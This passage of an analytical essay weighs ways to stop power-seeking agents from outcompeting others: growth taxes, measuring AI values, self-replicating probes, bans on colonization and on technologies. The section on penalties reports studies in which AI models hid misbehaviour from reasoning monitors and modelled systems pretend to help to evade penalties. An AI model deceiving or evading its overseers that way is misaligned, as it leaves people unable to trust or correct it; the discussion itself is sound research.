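In an example with invented numbers, power-maximisers reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a period. Everyone else spends something on living well, and their wealth grows by 4 per cent. The power-maximisers start with 1 per cent of all wealth, so the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's is 1 to 99. Each period multiplies this ratio by 1.05/1.04, an increase of slightly less than 1 per cent. The two groups have equal wealth after about 480 periods (ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.04)). After another 480 periods, the power-maximisers own 99 per cent of all wealth.

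Making these agents rarer at the start helps little. If they began with a millionth of all wealth, they would still own half after about 1,440 periods. Prevention that misses a few agents therefore only postpones the result.

A 20 per cent tax on the power-maximisers' growth reduces it from 5 per cent to 4, and their share stops rising. If the government gives the revenue to everyone else, a lower rate is enough. Let p be the power-maximisers' share of all wealth and t the tax rate. For each unit of total wealth, the tax raises 0.05tp, which adds 0.05tp/(1 − p) to the growth rate of the others. The two sides grow equally fast when

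0.05(1 − t) = 0.04 + 0.05tp/(1 − p),

which gives t = 20% × (1 − p). The rate is 19.8 per cent when the power-maximisers own 1 per cent of all wealth, and 10 per cent when they own half. Both sides then grow at 4 + p per cent a period. With p at one half this is 4.5 per cent, so everyone else grows faster than they would if there were no power-maximisers at all. In this example the taxed agents are useful in just the way that Bostrom thought some non-eudaemonic agents could be.

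A tax at the rate in the formula holds the power-maximisers' share constant, so if the government waits until they own half of everything, they will continue to own half. Reducing their share back to 1 per cent with a 40 per cent tax and no subsidy would take about 475 periods, and the government would have to pass that tax against their wishes when they already owned half of everything.

The example also assumes that the government knows whom to tax. Suppose that one power-maximiser in a hundred passes as an ordinary citizen. These hidden power-maximisers start with only 0.01 per cent of all wealth, but their wealth grows at 5 per cent per period while everyone else's, including that of the taxed power-maximisers, grows at 4 per cent. They own half of all wealth after about 960 periods. A tax that catches 99 per cent of its targets only doubles the time power-maximisers take to reach that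 share, and raising the rate does not slow the hidden ones, because they do not pay it. A subsidy makes things worse, because the hidden ones collect it too.

Mistakes do much less damage if they fall on different agents each time. If the tax reaches a random four fifths of the power-maximisers' growth in each period, a rate of 25 per cent works as well as a perfectly enforced rate of 20 per cent. So the government can tolerate many errors, as long as no group of power-maximisers can escape notice permanently.

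### Where the dangerous type begins

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that no complete power-maximisers exist today and that the first to appear will probably be partial. Carlsmith replied that the same arguments for control would apply along the whole gradient, where each step towards wanting power for its own sake may add a slight advantage. A charity that starts by raising money for a cause and ends up mainly pursuing its own growth has moved along this gradient, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should.

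A ban has to draw a line somewhere on the gradient, and competition then favours agents just on the permitted side. Suppose the law in the example forbids any agent whose values let it grow by 5 per cent or more. Agents that grow by 4.9 per cent remain legal, and starting from a 1 per cent share, they own half after about 530 periods instead of 480. A graduated tax that removed the whole advantage at every point would avoid this, but to set the rates, the government would have to measure values finely, not just identify extreme cases.

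The central authority could tax all growth above 4 per cent, regardless of agents' values. But some agents grow faster because they are more skilful or have invented something. The tax would take their gains too, giving them less reason to invent. To tax only the competitive asymmetries between values, the authority would have to separate the effect of an agent's values on its growth from that of its abilities.

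Regulators may not be able to tell good agents from their rivals by behaviour in time to act. Shulman's Eudaimonians expand at almost the same speed as the Locusts and begin to live well only when there is little left to claim. A tax on expansion would slow both and leave their relative positions unchanged, while a tax on the Locusts alone would require somebody to read their intentions. Regulating the rivals by their conduct becomes harder as good agents get better at copying them.

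It is also unclear what the regulator should examine. Carlsmith noted that selection works at many levels, and that some writers see capitalism as already pursuing power for its own sake. A company's pay and promotion rules might reward whatever makes it larger even if everyone who works there has decent values, and testing individual minds would not reveal the problem. Bostrom allowed for this when he counted the spread of forms of organization as a kind of reproduction that society could shape, but he did not explain how to judge an organization's values.

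### How well anyone can measure values

AI systems should be the easiest minds to examine, because researchers can put the same question to them thousands of times and vary the details. Some results are encouraging. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used questions from social surveys and found a "crystallized value core" in advanced language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They found that the choices fitted coherent rankings, and that this was more true of larger models.

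*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether such rankings survive a change of task. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad order of priorities held, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Measurements this imprecise might still identify an agent that wants only growth, but they would be a poor basis for a graduated tax, which depends on how much an agent wants growth compared with other things.

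Different kinds of test also give conflicting results. For *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models rate possible responses to a situation, choose between them, and write their own. Ratings and choices were linked in the expected direction in all 17 model set-ups that gave usable data, but only 10 met the study's standard for showing that ratings predicted choices. None met the standard for showing that the ratings and the model's own writing expressed the same values. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites comparisons from 2025 in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from those their choices revealed.

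These experiments attached no penalty to the answers. A regulator would penalize some answers, so agents could gain by giving the ones it wanted. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

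### Penalties that breed better liars

Lo and Zhao modelled an authority that cuts the reproduction of every AI system it judges to be self-directed, meaning that the system spends all its resources on copying itself. A system can carry on and take the penalty, help humans, pretend to help, or copy itself where the authority has no reach. In their worked case, helping reduces a system's offspring by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent, and copying itself out of reach by 20 per cent. The authority misjudges one system in ten, so it sometimes punishes helpful systems and spares self-directed ones, but it never detects systems that pretend to help.

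Honest helpers do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's offspring. If the penalty is weaker, selfish systems do better by accepting it. If it is stronger, pretenders do better than helpers, because helpers suffer the penalty one time in ten and pretenders never do. The range narrows as the authority's judgement gets worse, and with the same costs, the formulas give no workable penalty once the authority misjudges more than about 27 per cent of systems.

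The model's result depends on its costs, which are invented. If pretending cost three times as much as helping, even the maximum penalty would favour honest help at the original error rate. So a regulator can do as much good by raising the cost of deception as by raising the penalty. The model also counts any system that behaves helpfully as a success, even if its goal is power.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reaches a related result for AI systems that design their own successors. If real usefulness and deception both help a system reproduce, its descendants evolve both. The paper therefore suggests that it may help to base reproduction on an objective test, such as a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Such a test could select for competence, but steering evolution is meant to favour agents with conscious lives worth living, and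 no known computing task measures whether an agent has such a life.

Researchers disagree about how much control breeders have over what they breed. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2026 that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape the control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers have kept control of their animals for thousands of years, but they bred them for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help an animal outwit its owner. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI developers select for intelligence, which does help a system outwit its owner.

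The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Friederich compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders use foresight to select the traits they want, such as docility. They doubt that such selection will favour selfishness, even in a ruthless market. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Both sides accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous.

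The two sides disagree about how much a breeder can see. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that tests of complex AI systems examine only outward behaviour and can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. A farmer can safely miss an occasional bad-tempered bull, because it cannot make a million copies of itself overnight. If one missed agent can multiply like that, predicting how the typical agent will behave is not enough, and Müller and his colleagues have the stronger argument. Boudry's comparison holds better if breeders also control the copying, so that they can stop a bad line after they discover it.

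That suggests regulating something easier to observe than values. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that before regulators restrict how AI systems replicate, they need a repeatable test for when a system's capacity to evolve justifies the restriction. Such a test would check whether a system can copy itself, whether the copies vary and pass on their differences, and whether some spread faster than others. It could identify agents that might outcompete the rest without determining what they want, but it would not distinguish a self-copying Eudaimonian from a Locust.

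## Limiting expansion into space

An authority can forbid its subjects to settle other stars without knowing what they want, because it only needs to know who is leaving. Distance also weakens every other kind of control, since taxes and bans work only where somebody can enforce them. A colony 25 light years away receives its instructions 25 years late. If it ignores them and founds colonies of its own, its descendants may eventually own more than the civilization it came from. Advocates of control therefore worry about expansion more than almost any other activity, because one lineage that escapes could undo success everywhere else.

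### The quarrel over self-copying probes

The worry that self-copying space probes might mutate is older than the literature on competitive values. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Michael Arbib with the first suggestion in a scientific publication, in 1974, that space probes might copy themselves. Arbib immediately asked what would happen if the probes started to mutate. By 1980 Freitas had worked out a design in which a probe would deliver a 443-ton seed factory to another star system. The factory would double in size about every 54 years until it was large enough to build and launch new probes.

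The physicist Frank Tipler (1980) used these probes to argue that there are no intelligent aliens. By estimates from that period, self-copying probes could fill the Galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, a short time compared with its age of more than 10 billion years. Probes from any civilization much older than ours should therefore already be here. Nobody has found one, so Tipler concluded that no such civilization exists.

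Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They argued that a civilization capable of building such probes would also understand why it shouldn't. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports that the descendants of a single probe, multiplying exponentially, could convert the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of themselves within 2 million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) says Sagan and Newman feared that a mutation might make the probes destroy their makers' home world or exceed any reasonable limit on their numbers. Readers of *Physics Today* had raised similar fears in letters in 1982. In Science Frontiers' summary, one reader described humans as a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a tendency to explore that had already invaded the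 Earth.

The 2-million-year figure depends on how fast the probes multiply. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate than Tipler had. If nothing else stopped the growth, a lower rate would only postpone the result. The weaker part of their reply is the claim that every civilization able to build the probes would refrain throughout its history, since a single exception could fill the Galaxy. A commenter on the Centauri Dreams article pointed out that people built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons even though those are suicidal too.

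Tipler had conceded in his original paper that probes might mutate but, like Bostrom later, thought engineers could make any mutated copy fail. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a short code that stops matching if the data change, might be enough. He also compares the danger of a runaway probe with cancer. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. If probes were only as reliable as cells, the risk of one runaway in the whole Galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

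This comparison assumes that each star needs only one replication. If the probe at each star replaced itself every 10,000 years for a billion years, the total would equal the number of cell divisions in a human body, eliminating the advantage. Cells in a body can also destroy a faulty neighbor, while a faulty probe may be light years from the nearest healthy one.

Wiley also argues that advanced probes would be at least as intelligent as humans and would recognize dangerous offspring. If we cannot imagine a group of wise human explorers turning into a cancer, he writes, we should not expect it of probes either. But people who want to control expansion worry particularly about intelligent colonists, whose aims may change as they learn. Wiley sets aside the case of a builder who releases a runaway probe on purpose, because neither side in the 1980s debate was considering it. That case would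 be the main concern of a government trying to keep power-maximisers out of space.

### Capping the number of copies

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), the engineer Alex Ellery proposed building a limit on replication into each probe. He took the idea from telomeres, the caps on the ends of DNA that get shorter each time a cell divides. Once they are too short, the cell stops dividing, and the number of divisions possible before then is called the Hayflick limit. A probe could carry a similar counter and pass on a lower number to each of its copies. A counter set to 37 doublings would produce enough probes for 100 billion stars, and then all replication would stop.

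Ellery found that such counters are vulnerable to the same kind of runaway growth as cancer. A probe whose counter breaks also has a huge advantage, because it can keep multiplying after the others have stopped. If counters break once in a trillion copyings, the chance that at least one breaks over 100 billion copyings is about 10 per cent. Extra counters greatly reduce this risk. With three independent counters that each fail once in a million copyings, the chance that all three ever fail in the same probe, anywhere in the Galaxy, is about one in ten million. But someone who wants a probe without limits can leave out three counters almost as easily as one.

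Another possibility is to expand slowly and inspect every step. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that advanced AI would choose slow, auditable replication because it would regard uncontrolled copying as a major risk. Slow replication gives inspectors time to find faults, but it works only if nobody faster is competing for the same stars.

Hunting down a line that has escaped may be impossible. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilizations might have built machines that prey on probes. Wiley discusses a later version of the idea, in which some probes mutate and begin to eat the others, and he doubts that the predators could keep up. Their prey would be spreading in every direction at top speed, and the predators would also have to stop to copy themselves. A predator that stopped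 less often might overtake its prey in one direction but not in all of them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds that in the standard predator-prey model, the two populations rise and fall in cycles and the prey does not die out. Both works use these arguments to defend the idea that probes could fill the Galaxy, but the arguments also count against any plan to police space by sending hunters after rule-breakers.

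### Why a world government might ban colonization

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that governments would try to control expansion into space. Foragers enforced norms within bands, farmers enforced them across larger societies, and modern states already coordinate on many rules worldwide. Few people want to reverse this trend toward wider control, even when governments keep failing at some task. Futurists often want more global control, to manage overpopulation, economic competition and drifting values, or to stop evolution from eliminating consciousness. Hanson expected artificial life to speed up natural selection within a few centuries, at about the time a strong world government would be in place to deal with the results.

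An independent colony could undo the central government's work by lifting the limits on reproduction, letting its values drift, or developing industries that outcompete those at home. Its independence would also lower the status of the central government's leaders. Hanson therefore expected the authorities to want either a ban on colonization beyond some manageable distance or tight control over every colony.

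Tight control would be very difficult. Distant colonists could not take part in government as equals without slowing every decision enormously. A commenter on the post imagined sending each colony a governor and a large garrison, then wondered why they would obey. A colony 25 light years away would wait 50 years for the answer to a question. Fresh troops travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 275 years after the governor requested them. The remaining option is the ban, which is simpler because the government only has to watch its own territory.

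The post forecasts such a ban but doesn't recommend it. Hanson was partly speculating about UFOs, which he thought might come from a civilization that had enforced such a ban on itself for millions of years. The forecast doesn't depend on that speculation, and the motives he describes are ordinary. It is less clear whether a ban could last. Another commenter noted that thousands of people escape from North Korea every year, even though it has the strictest limits on emigration of any country.

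### One defection among a million colonies

North Korea survives those escapes, but a ban on expansion might fail after just one, since a single group that gets away can go on multiplying. Hanson called this the single failure problem, and he thought it would get worse as colonies became more numerous, distant and technologically advanced.

Suppose there are a million colonies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, meaning that it drops the rules and expands as fast as it can. The chance that none defects is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one defection is about 63 per cent. With ten million colonies, the chance of at least one defection is more than 99.99 per cent.

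This calculation treats the colonies as independent, but colonies that run the same software under the same constitution will tend to fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw makes either all of them defect or none, and the chance of any defection is back to one in a million. Making colonies alike could thus make a first defection much less likely, but if it did happen, there might be no loyal colonies left to resist. If loyal colonies remain and can defend what they have, a single defection does less damage, because the defectors get only what nobody has claimed.

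Bostrom treated the problem as basically technical in a footnote to his 2004 paper. His singleton would give all its colonizers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require them to give their descendants the same desire. Another would require them to verify this more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could also postpone wide colonization until it had the technology to keep itself stable.

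The chance that a colony defects must fall faster than the number of colonies grows, not merely approach zero. If the number of colonies doubles every generation and the chance of defection per colony halves, each generation adds as much risk as the one before, and over enough generations a defection becomes practically certain. If the chance per colony instead falls by 60 per cent every generation, each generation adds only 80 per cent as much risk as the last. If a first generation of 1,000 colonies with a one-in-a-million chance each adds a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk over all generations is then about 0.5 per cent.

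In practice, the Galaxy would fill up first. Starting with 1,000 colonies, 27 doublings are enough to settle more than 100 billion stars. If the chance of defection per colony never fell, about 270,000 colonies would defect. If that chance halved with each doubling, the total risk would be only about 3 per cent, but the chance for each of the last colonies would have to be about one in 134 trillion. No singleton could confirm such a figure by experience, since that would take about a thousand times as many trials as there are colonies. It would have to rely on mathematical proof or on many layers of independent checks.

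Even these figures are based on only one decision per colony. A settled galaxy would have to stay loyal indefinitely, so the chance of defection would have to keep falling after every star was settled. Postponing expansion is the most useful part of Bostrom's answer, because a singleton that waits can improve its methods before it has any colonies to lose.

### Torres and Deudney against expansion, and Ćirković's reply

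The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 for delaying space colonization as long as possible. Torres expected colonists to evolve into many posthuman species, each with its own culture, politics and religion. No government could rule them all, so they would live in what Thomas Hobbes called a state of war. They would fear their neighbours even when they were not fighting them, and their weapons could be powerful enough to destroy whole galaxies. Torres thought colonization would more likely produce suffering on an enormous scale, although most writers on the long-term future had seen it as protection against extinction.

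The political scientist Daniel Deudney also opposed large-scale colonization in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, but his objection applies even within the Solar System, where light-speed delays are short. He argued that the main effect of rockets so far has been to make nuclear war easier to start and harder to survive. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Deudney favoured space activities that protect the Earth, including arms control, and wanted to give up on settling other worlds for the foreseeable future.

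The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He complained that Torres treated every kind of colonization alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System and years or decades to reach nearby stars, delays he compared to those that ancient empires coped with. Only a civilization spread across the whole Galaxy or beyond would face delays long enough to have some of the effects Torres described. Ćirković also dismissed the galaxy-destroying weapons, because scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy, and would last at least tens of millions of years.

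Ćirković did not expect postbiological civilizations to be warlike, since aggression and territorial drives come from natural selection, which he thought such civilizations would leave behind. This is the weakest part of his reply, because selection doesn't need genes. In Hanson's model, it acts on the colonists' aims. To argue that absurd goals would die out, Ćirković wrote elsewhere in the same paper that an agent that maximises spaceships would quickly defeat one that maximises paperclips and would probably fill the universe with its values. But a universe full of agents that only want more spaceships is very close to what advocates of control are trying to prevent.

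Ćirković's most serious charge is that Torres's reasoning would justify repression on Earth. Torres argued that colonization is bad because it leads to diversity, which leads to war. But advanced technology would create very different kinds of minds on Earth too, and enemies who share a planet can reach each other far more easily than enemies in different star systems. A government that accepted the argument would therefore also have to suppress diversity at home, by force if necessary. Ćirković found this repugnant and wrote that the greatest evils in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. He added in a footnote that much of this objection could also apply to Bostrom's singleton.

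The charge is convincing against people who object to diversity itself, but less so against people who object to losing supervision. People who live close together can fight more easily, but their government can also watch them, respond within hours, and change a rule that isn't working. Someone could consistently welcome a great variety of minds on Earth and still forbid them to leave. But under such a ban, people whose way of life the majority dislikes would lose something important, because they could no longer escape by moving away.

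### Dangers that grow with every settlement

Jordan Stone, a doctoral student, gave a different reason for limits in a 2025 post, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Some disasters could destroy a civilization no matter how widely it had spread. Stone's list includes vacuum decay, hostile self-copying machines, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Many settlements protect a civilization against asteroids and volcanoes, but not against a disaster that spreads from star to star. Every new settlement also adds somebody who could start such a disaster.

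Stone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how fast this risk accumulates. If people settled 100 billion star systems, their civilization would face 100 billion centuries' worth of the risk every century. Even if each system had only a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the Galaxy would face about a 10 per cent chance in the first century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

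Preventing a disaster such as vacuum decay would take stricter control than keeping power-maximisers from winning, because a small group that can trigger one doesn't need to grow first. In the 2025 post, Stone wrote that a government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to know every way of causing such a disaster, detect anyone who tried, and be able to stop them. Stone conceded that this basically describes God and sounds authoritarian, but still thought interstellar missions might have to be prevented until such a government existed. A slow early mission would not necessarily be fatal, because faster ships could catch up with the settlers and invite them to join.

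In the follow-up, Stone looked for milder options. If causing the worst disasters takes at least a star's worth of energy, a law could limit how much any civilization owns. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else could uphold the limit, or the civilizations could promise to unite against whoever exceeded it. Stone worried that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself, and that among billions of civilizations a few would probably combine their resources anyway. Jacob Watts, whom Stone quotes, suggested building a monitor into every settlement's infrastructure. It would look only for preparations for such a disaster, alert others if it found any, and delete everything else it saw. Stone also considered sending out machines to gather energy and materials while every independent mind stayed at home.

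The physics behind all this is very uncertain. Stone's estimate of the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent. Ćirković, in his earlier reply to Torres, called it irresponsible to assert that the vacuum appears to be unstable. He recommended the "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made risk if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk, traditionally about one in 100 million per year. The test makes sense for a danger to one planet, but if each of 100 billion systems had an annual chance just below that threshold of destroying all the others, one could expect about a thousand such disasters a year.

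A better reply, which Stone takes seriously, is that advanced civilizations may come to agree about morality. They would only need to agree not to do things that could destroy everyone. If they did, the chance of disaster per system might fall fast enough to keep the total risk small, which Bostrom's plan also requires. However, Stone thinks the most likely motive for causing such a disaster is a wish to end suffering across the Galaxy. Civilizations that agreed on morality might still cause one if they found enough suffering.

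### Meeting a civilization that did not hold back

A ban on expansion would not bind any aliens. Hanson expected humanity's descendants, if they last that long, to meet aggressively expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and he wrote that a ban would put our descendants at a great disadvantage when that happened. But he doubted that this would deter a government from imposing one, since the danger is so distant and officials could point out that nobody has proved such aliens exist.

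Ćirković made the same objection to Torres. If humans stay at home, they leave the universe to whichever species expands, and that species may have very different values and be better at inflicting suffering. If Torres is right that expanding factions fight each other, one of them could easily destroy or enslave a humanity confined to Earth. If Torres is wrong and the aliens are friendly, humans might live on in a kind of zoo. Even if humanity is the first intelligent species in the Galaxy, staying at home means a later one will settle it.

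Stone agreed that if there are aliens, humans cannot keep the number of powerful civilizations low just by not expanding. Imposing rules on species that share no history with humans would also be much harder than imposing them on human colonies. But the possibility of aliens isn't always a reason to expand. If aliens might trigger vacuum decay, a civilization is no safer from them with a million colonies than with one.

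Aliens are a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay. Suppose that humanity has rivals 2 billion light years away on every side, that everyone expands at almost the speed of light, and that the expansion of the universe makes no difference. If everyone starts now, humanity meets its rivals a billion light years from home. If humanity waits a million years, it meets them half a million light years closer and loses about 0.15 per cent of the volume it could have settled. That would be a small loss in exchange for a million years to learn how to keep colonists loyal, while a permanent ban would give up nearly the whole volume.

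Humanity would lose much more by waiting if its rivals were close. If they were only 2 million light years away, the same delay would lose humanity seven eighths of the volume. Humanity could try to claim distant resources in the meantime by sending out only the harvesting machines that Stone considered. But those machines would have to stay obedient for as long as colonists would, and if they copied themselves from star to star, one faulty machine could start the runaway that Sagan and Newman feared.

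## Banning or delaying technologies

A runaway line of space probes can exist only if someone knows how to build a self-copying machine. If nobody did, no government would have to inspect probes. Technology bans are meant to close other routes to power in the same way. Without cheap copying of minds, no population could double within days, so Bostrom's uploads would not drive incomes down to subsistence. Without autonomous AI, anyone who wanted to devote all resources to growth would still need human workers, who want time for leisure.

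Like a limit on expansion, a ban needs no test of values, so nobody can escape it by hiding theirs. But it burdens everyone and doesn't remove advantages that work more slowly. The Hutterites, for example, outgrew their neighbours with nothing more advanced than farming. If a ban reduced the power-maximisers' growth in the earlier example from 5 per cent a period to 4.1, they would still come to own half of all wealth, but after about 4,800 periods instead of 480.

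A delay is easier to sustain than a permanent ban because it only has to last until people are better prepared. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone breaks the ban and gets away with it. A 20-year delay then has an 82 per cent chance of lasting its full term, while a permanent ban has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. However, a delay achieves little unless something improves in the meantime, such as defences or methods for reading an AI system's values. Licensing instead lets approved users have the technology under supervision. Everyone else keeps some of the benefits, but somebody must decide whom to trust.

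### Joy's appeal and Kurzweil's answer

In *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, famously called for a ban. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms, because their products might copy themselves. Joy wrote that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb blows up only once.

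Joy quoted a warning from the roboticist Hans Moravec that is similar to the worry about competitive values. When the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought taxation might prevent this and support humans in style for a long while. Joy's own case rested more on accidents and terrorism, such as an engineered plague or tiny replicators that consume all living things.

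He considered two other options. People might scatter into space, but he expected their problems to follow them. They might build defensive shields, but a shield of self-copying machines could itself attack the biosphere. That left relinquishment, his term for giving up some kinds of research. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was later followed by treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time because companies rather than armies were developing the technologies. Inspectors would have to enter ordinary businesses on an unprecedented scale, compromising privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules.

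The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that abandoning broad fields would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also denied that nanotechnology was a separate field that could be given up, since it grows out of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a committee of the US Congress that relinquishing it would mean relinquishing essentially all technology, which would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario".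 Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, added that a ban would stop people from developing defences. He gave the example of computer viruses, which programmers have largely contained because knowledge of how they work is widespread.

How much work would continue underground depends on what it requires. A few people can alter a microbe in a small laboratory, but a factory for advanced chips is hard to hide. Secret projects also tend to have less money and fewer staff, so a ban can delay a technology even if some people evade it. But if only people willing to break the law develop the technology during the delay, the ban gives an advantage to the least scrupulous. Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses is also weaker than he suggested, because programmers can repair their software after an attack, while people might get no second chance against a replicator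 that consumes living things.

Kurzweil did accept narrow bans. He endorsed a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a machine must get its copying instructions from a secure central server. Merkle's design is close to a licence, and it could also limit competition, since whoever ran the server could cap each owner's copies whatever the owner's values. But like the counters Ellery proposed for space probes, it restrains only machines whose builders include it.

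### The vulnerable world and its police

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thought only luck had kept them from drawing a black one so far.

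He imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and threats of punishment would not deter them all. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

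- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns.
- Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

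His main example is destruction by a few people, which differs from a slow victory for bad values because a power-maximiser usually wants to own an intact economy. The paper also covers wars between states, accidents, and small harms that add up, such as pollution. But preventing either destruction by a few or the victory of bad values seems to require an authority that can keep everyone from using some technology, so many of the same controls appear in both discussions.

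Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. Bostrom guessed that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to ruin civilization. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere within a range of six orders of magnitude, each equally likely. Halving the number of destroyers prevents ruin only if the number needed lies between half the current number and the current number, and the chance of that is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6, or about 5 per cent. If the range is three orders of magnitude, the chance is about 10 per cent.

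Bostrom also rejected a general ban on new technology. It would have to stop inventive work almost everywhere, and he considered the resulting stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. He preferred to delay dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because he thought the benefit of cheaper nuclear power did not justify making bombs easier to build. He also suggested a kind of licensing for biotechnology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. But such measures cover only particular dangers, and some only postpone them.

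For general protection, Bostrom turned to preventive policing, which he illustrated with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom wrote that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total is roughly $1.1 trillion, which is below 1 per cent of world GDP if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly above 1 per cent if it is not.

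Bostrom's hypothetical price of $140 covers only the monitoring. False alarms would be a much greater burden because of the time and liberty people would lose. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, officers would have to check 770,000 innocent people. Bostrom expected that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might even support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

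He argued that governments might have to build the system in advance, because the warning could be as short as hours or days. They could then leave it mostly unused. He conceded that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", which he hoped to reduce by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the recordings. He did not judge whether the whole scheme would be desirable on balance.

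The case for rushing to ban or delay a technology is weaker when the danger is competition between values. Power-maximisers with a small advantage would need a very long time to take over, and their holdings would become easy to notice as they grew, so a government could usually act after the takeover had begun. It would need constant surveillance mainly if one person could secretly release something that multiplied quickly on its own.

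### Objections to Bostrom's case

Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a 2018 post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, hacking or other means. He also worried that laws designed for extreme cases would be bad laws. The lack of such data counts against people who say the danger is already growing, but less against Bostrom, since a single invention could end a long run of safe ones.

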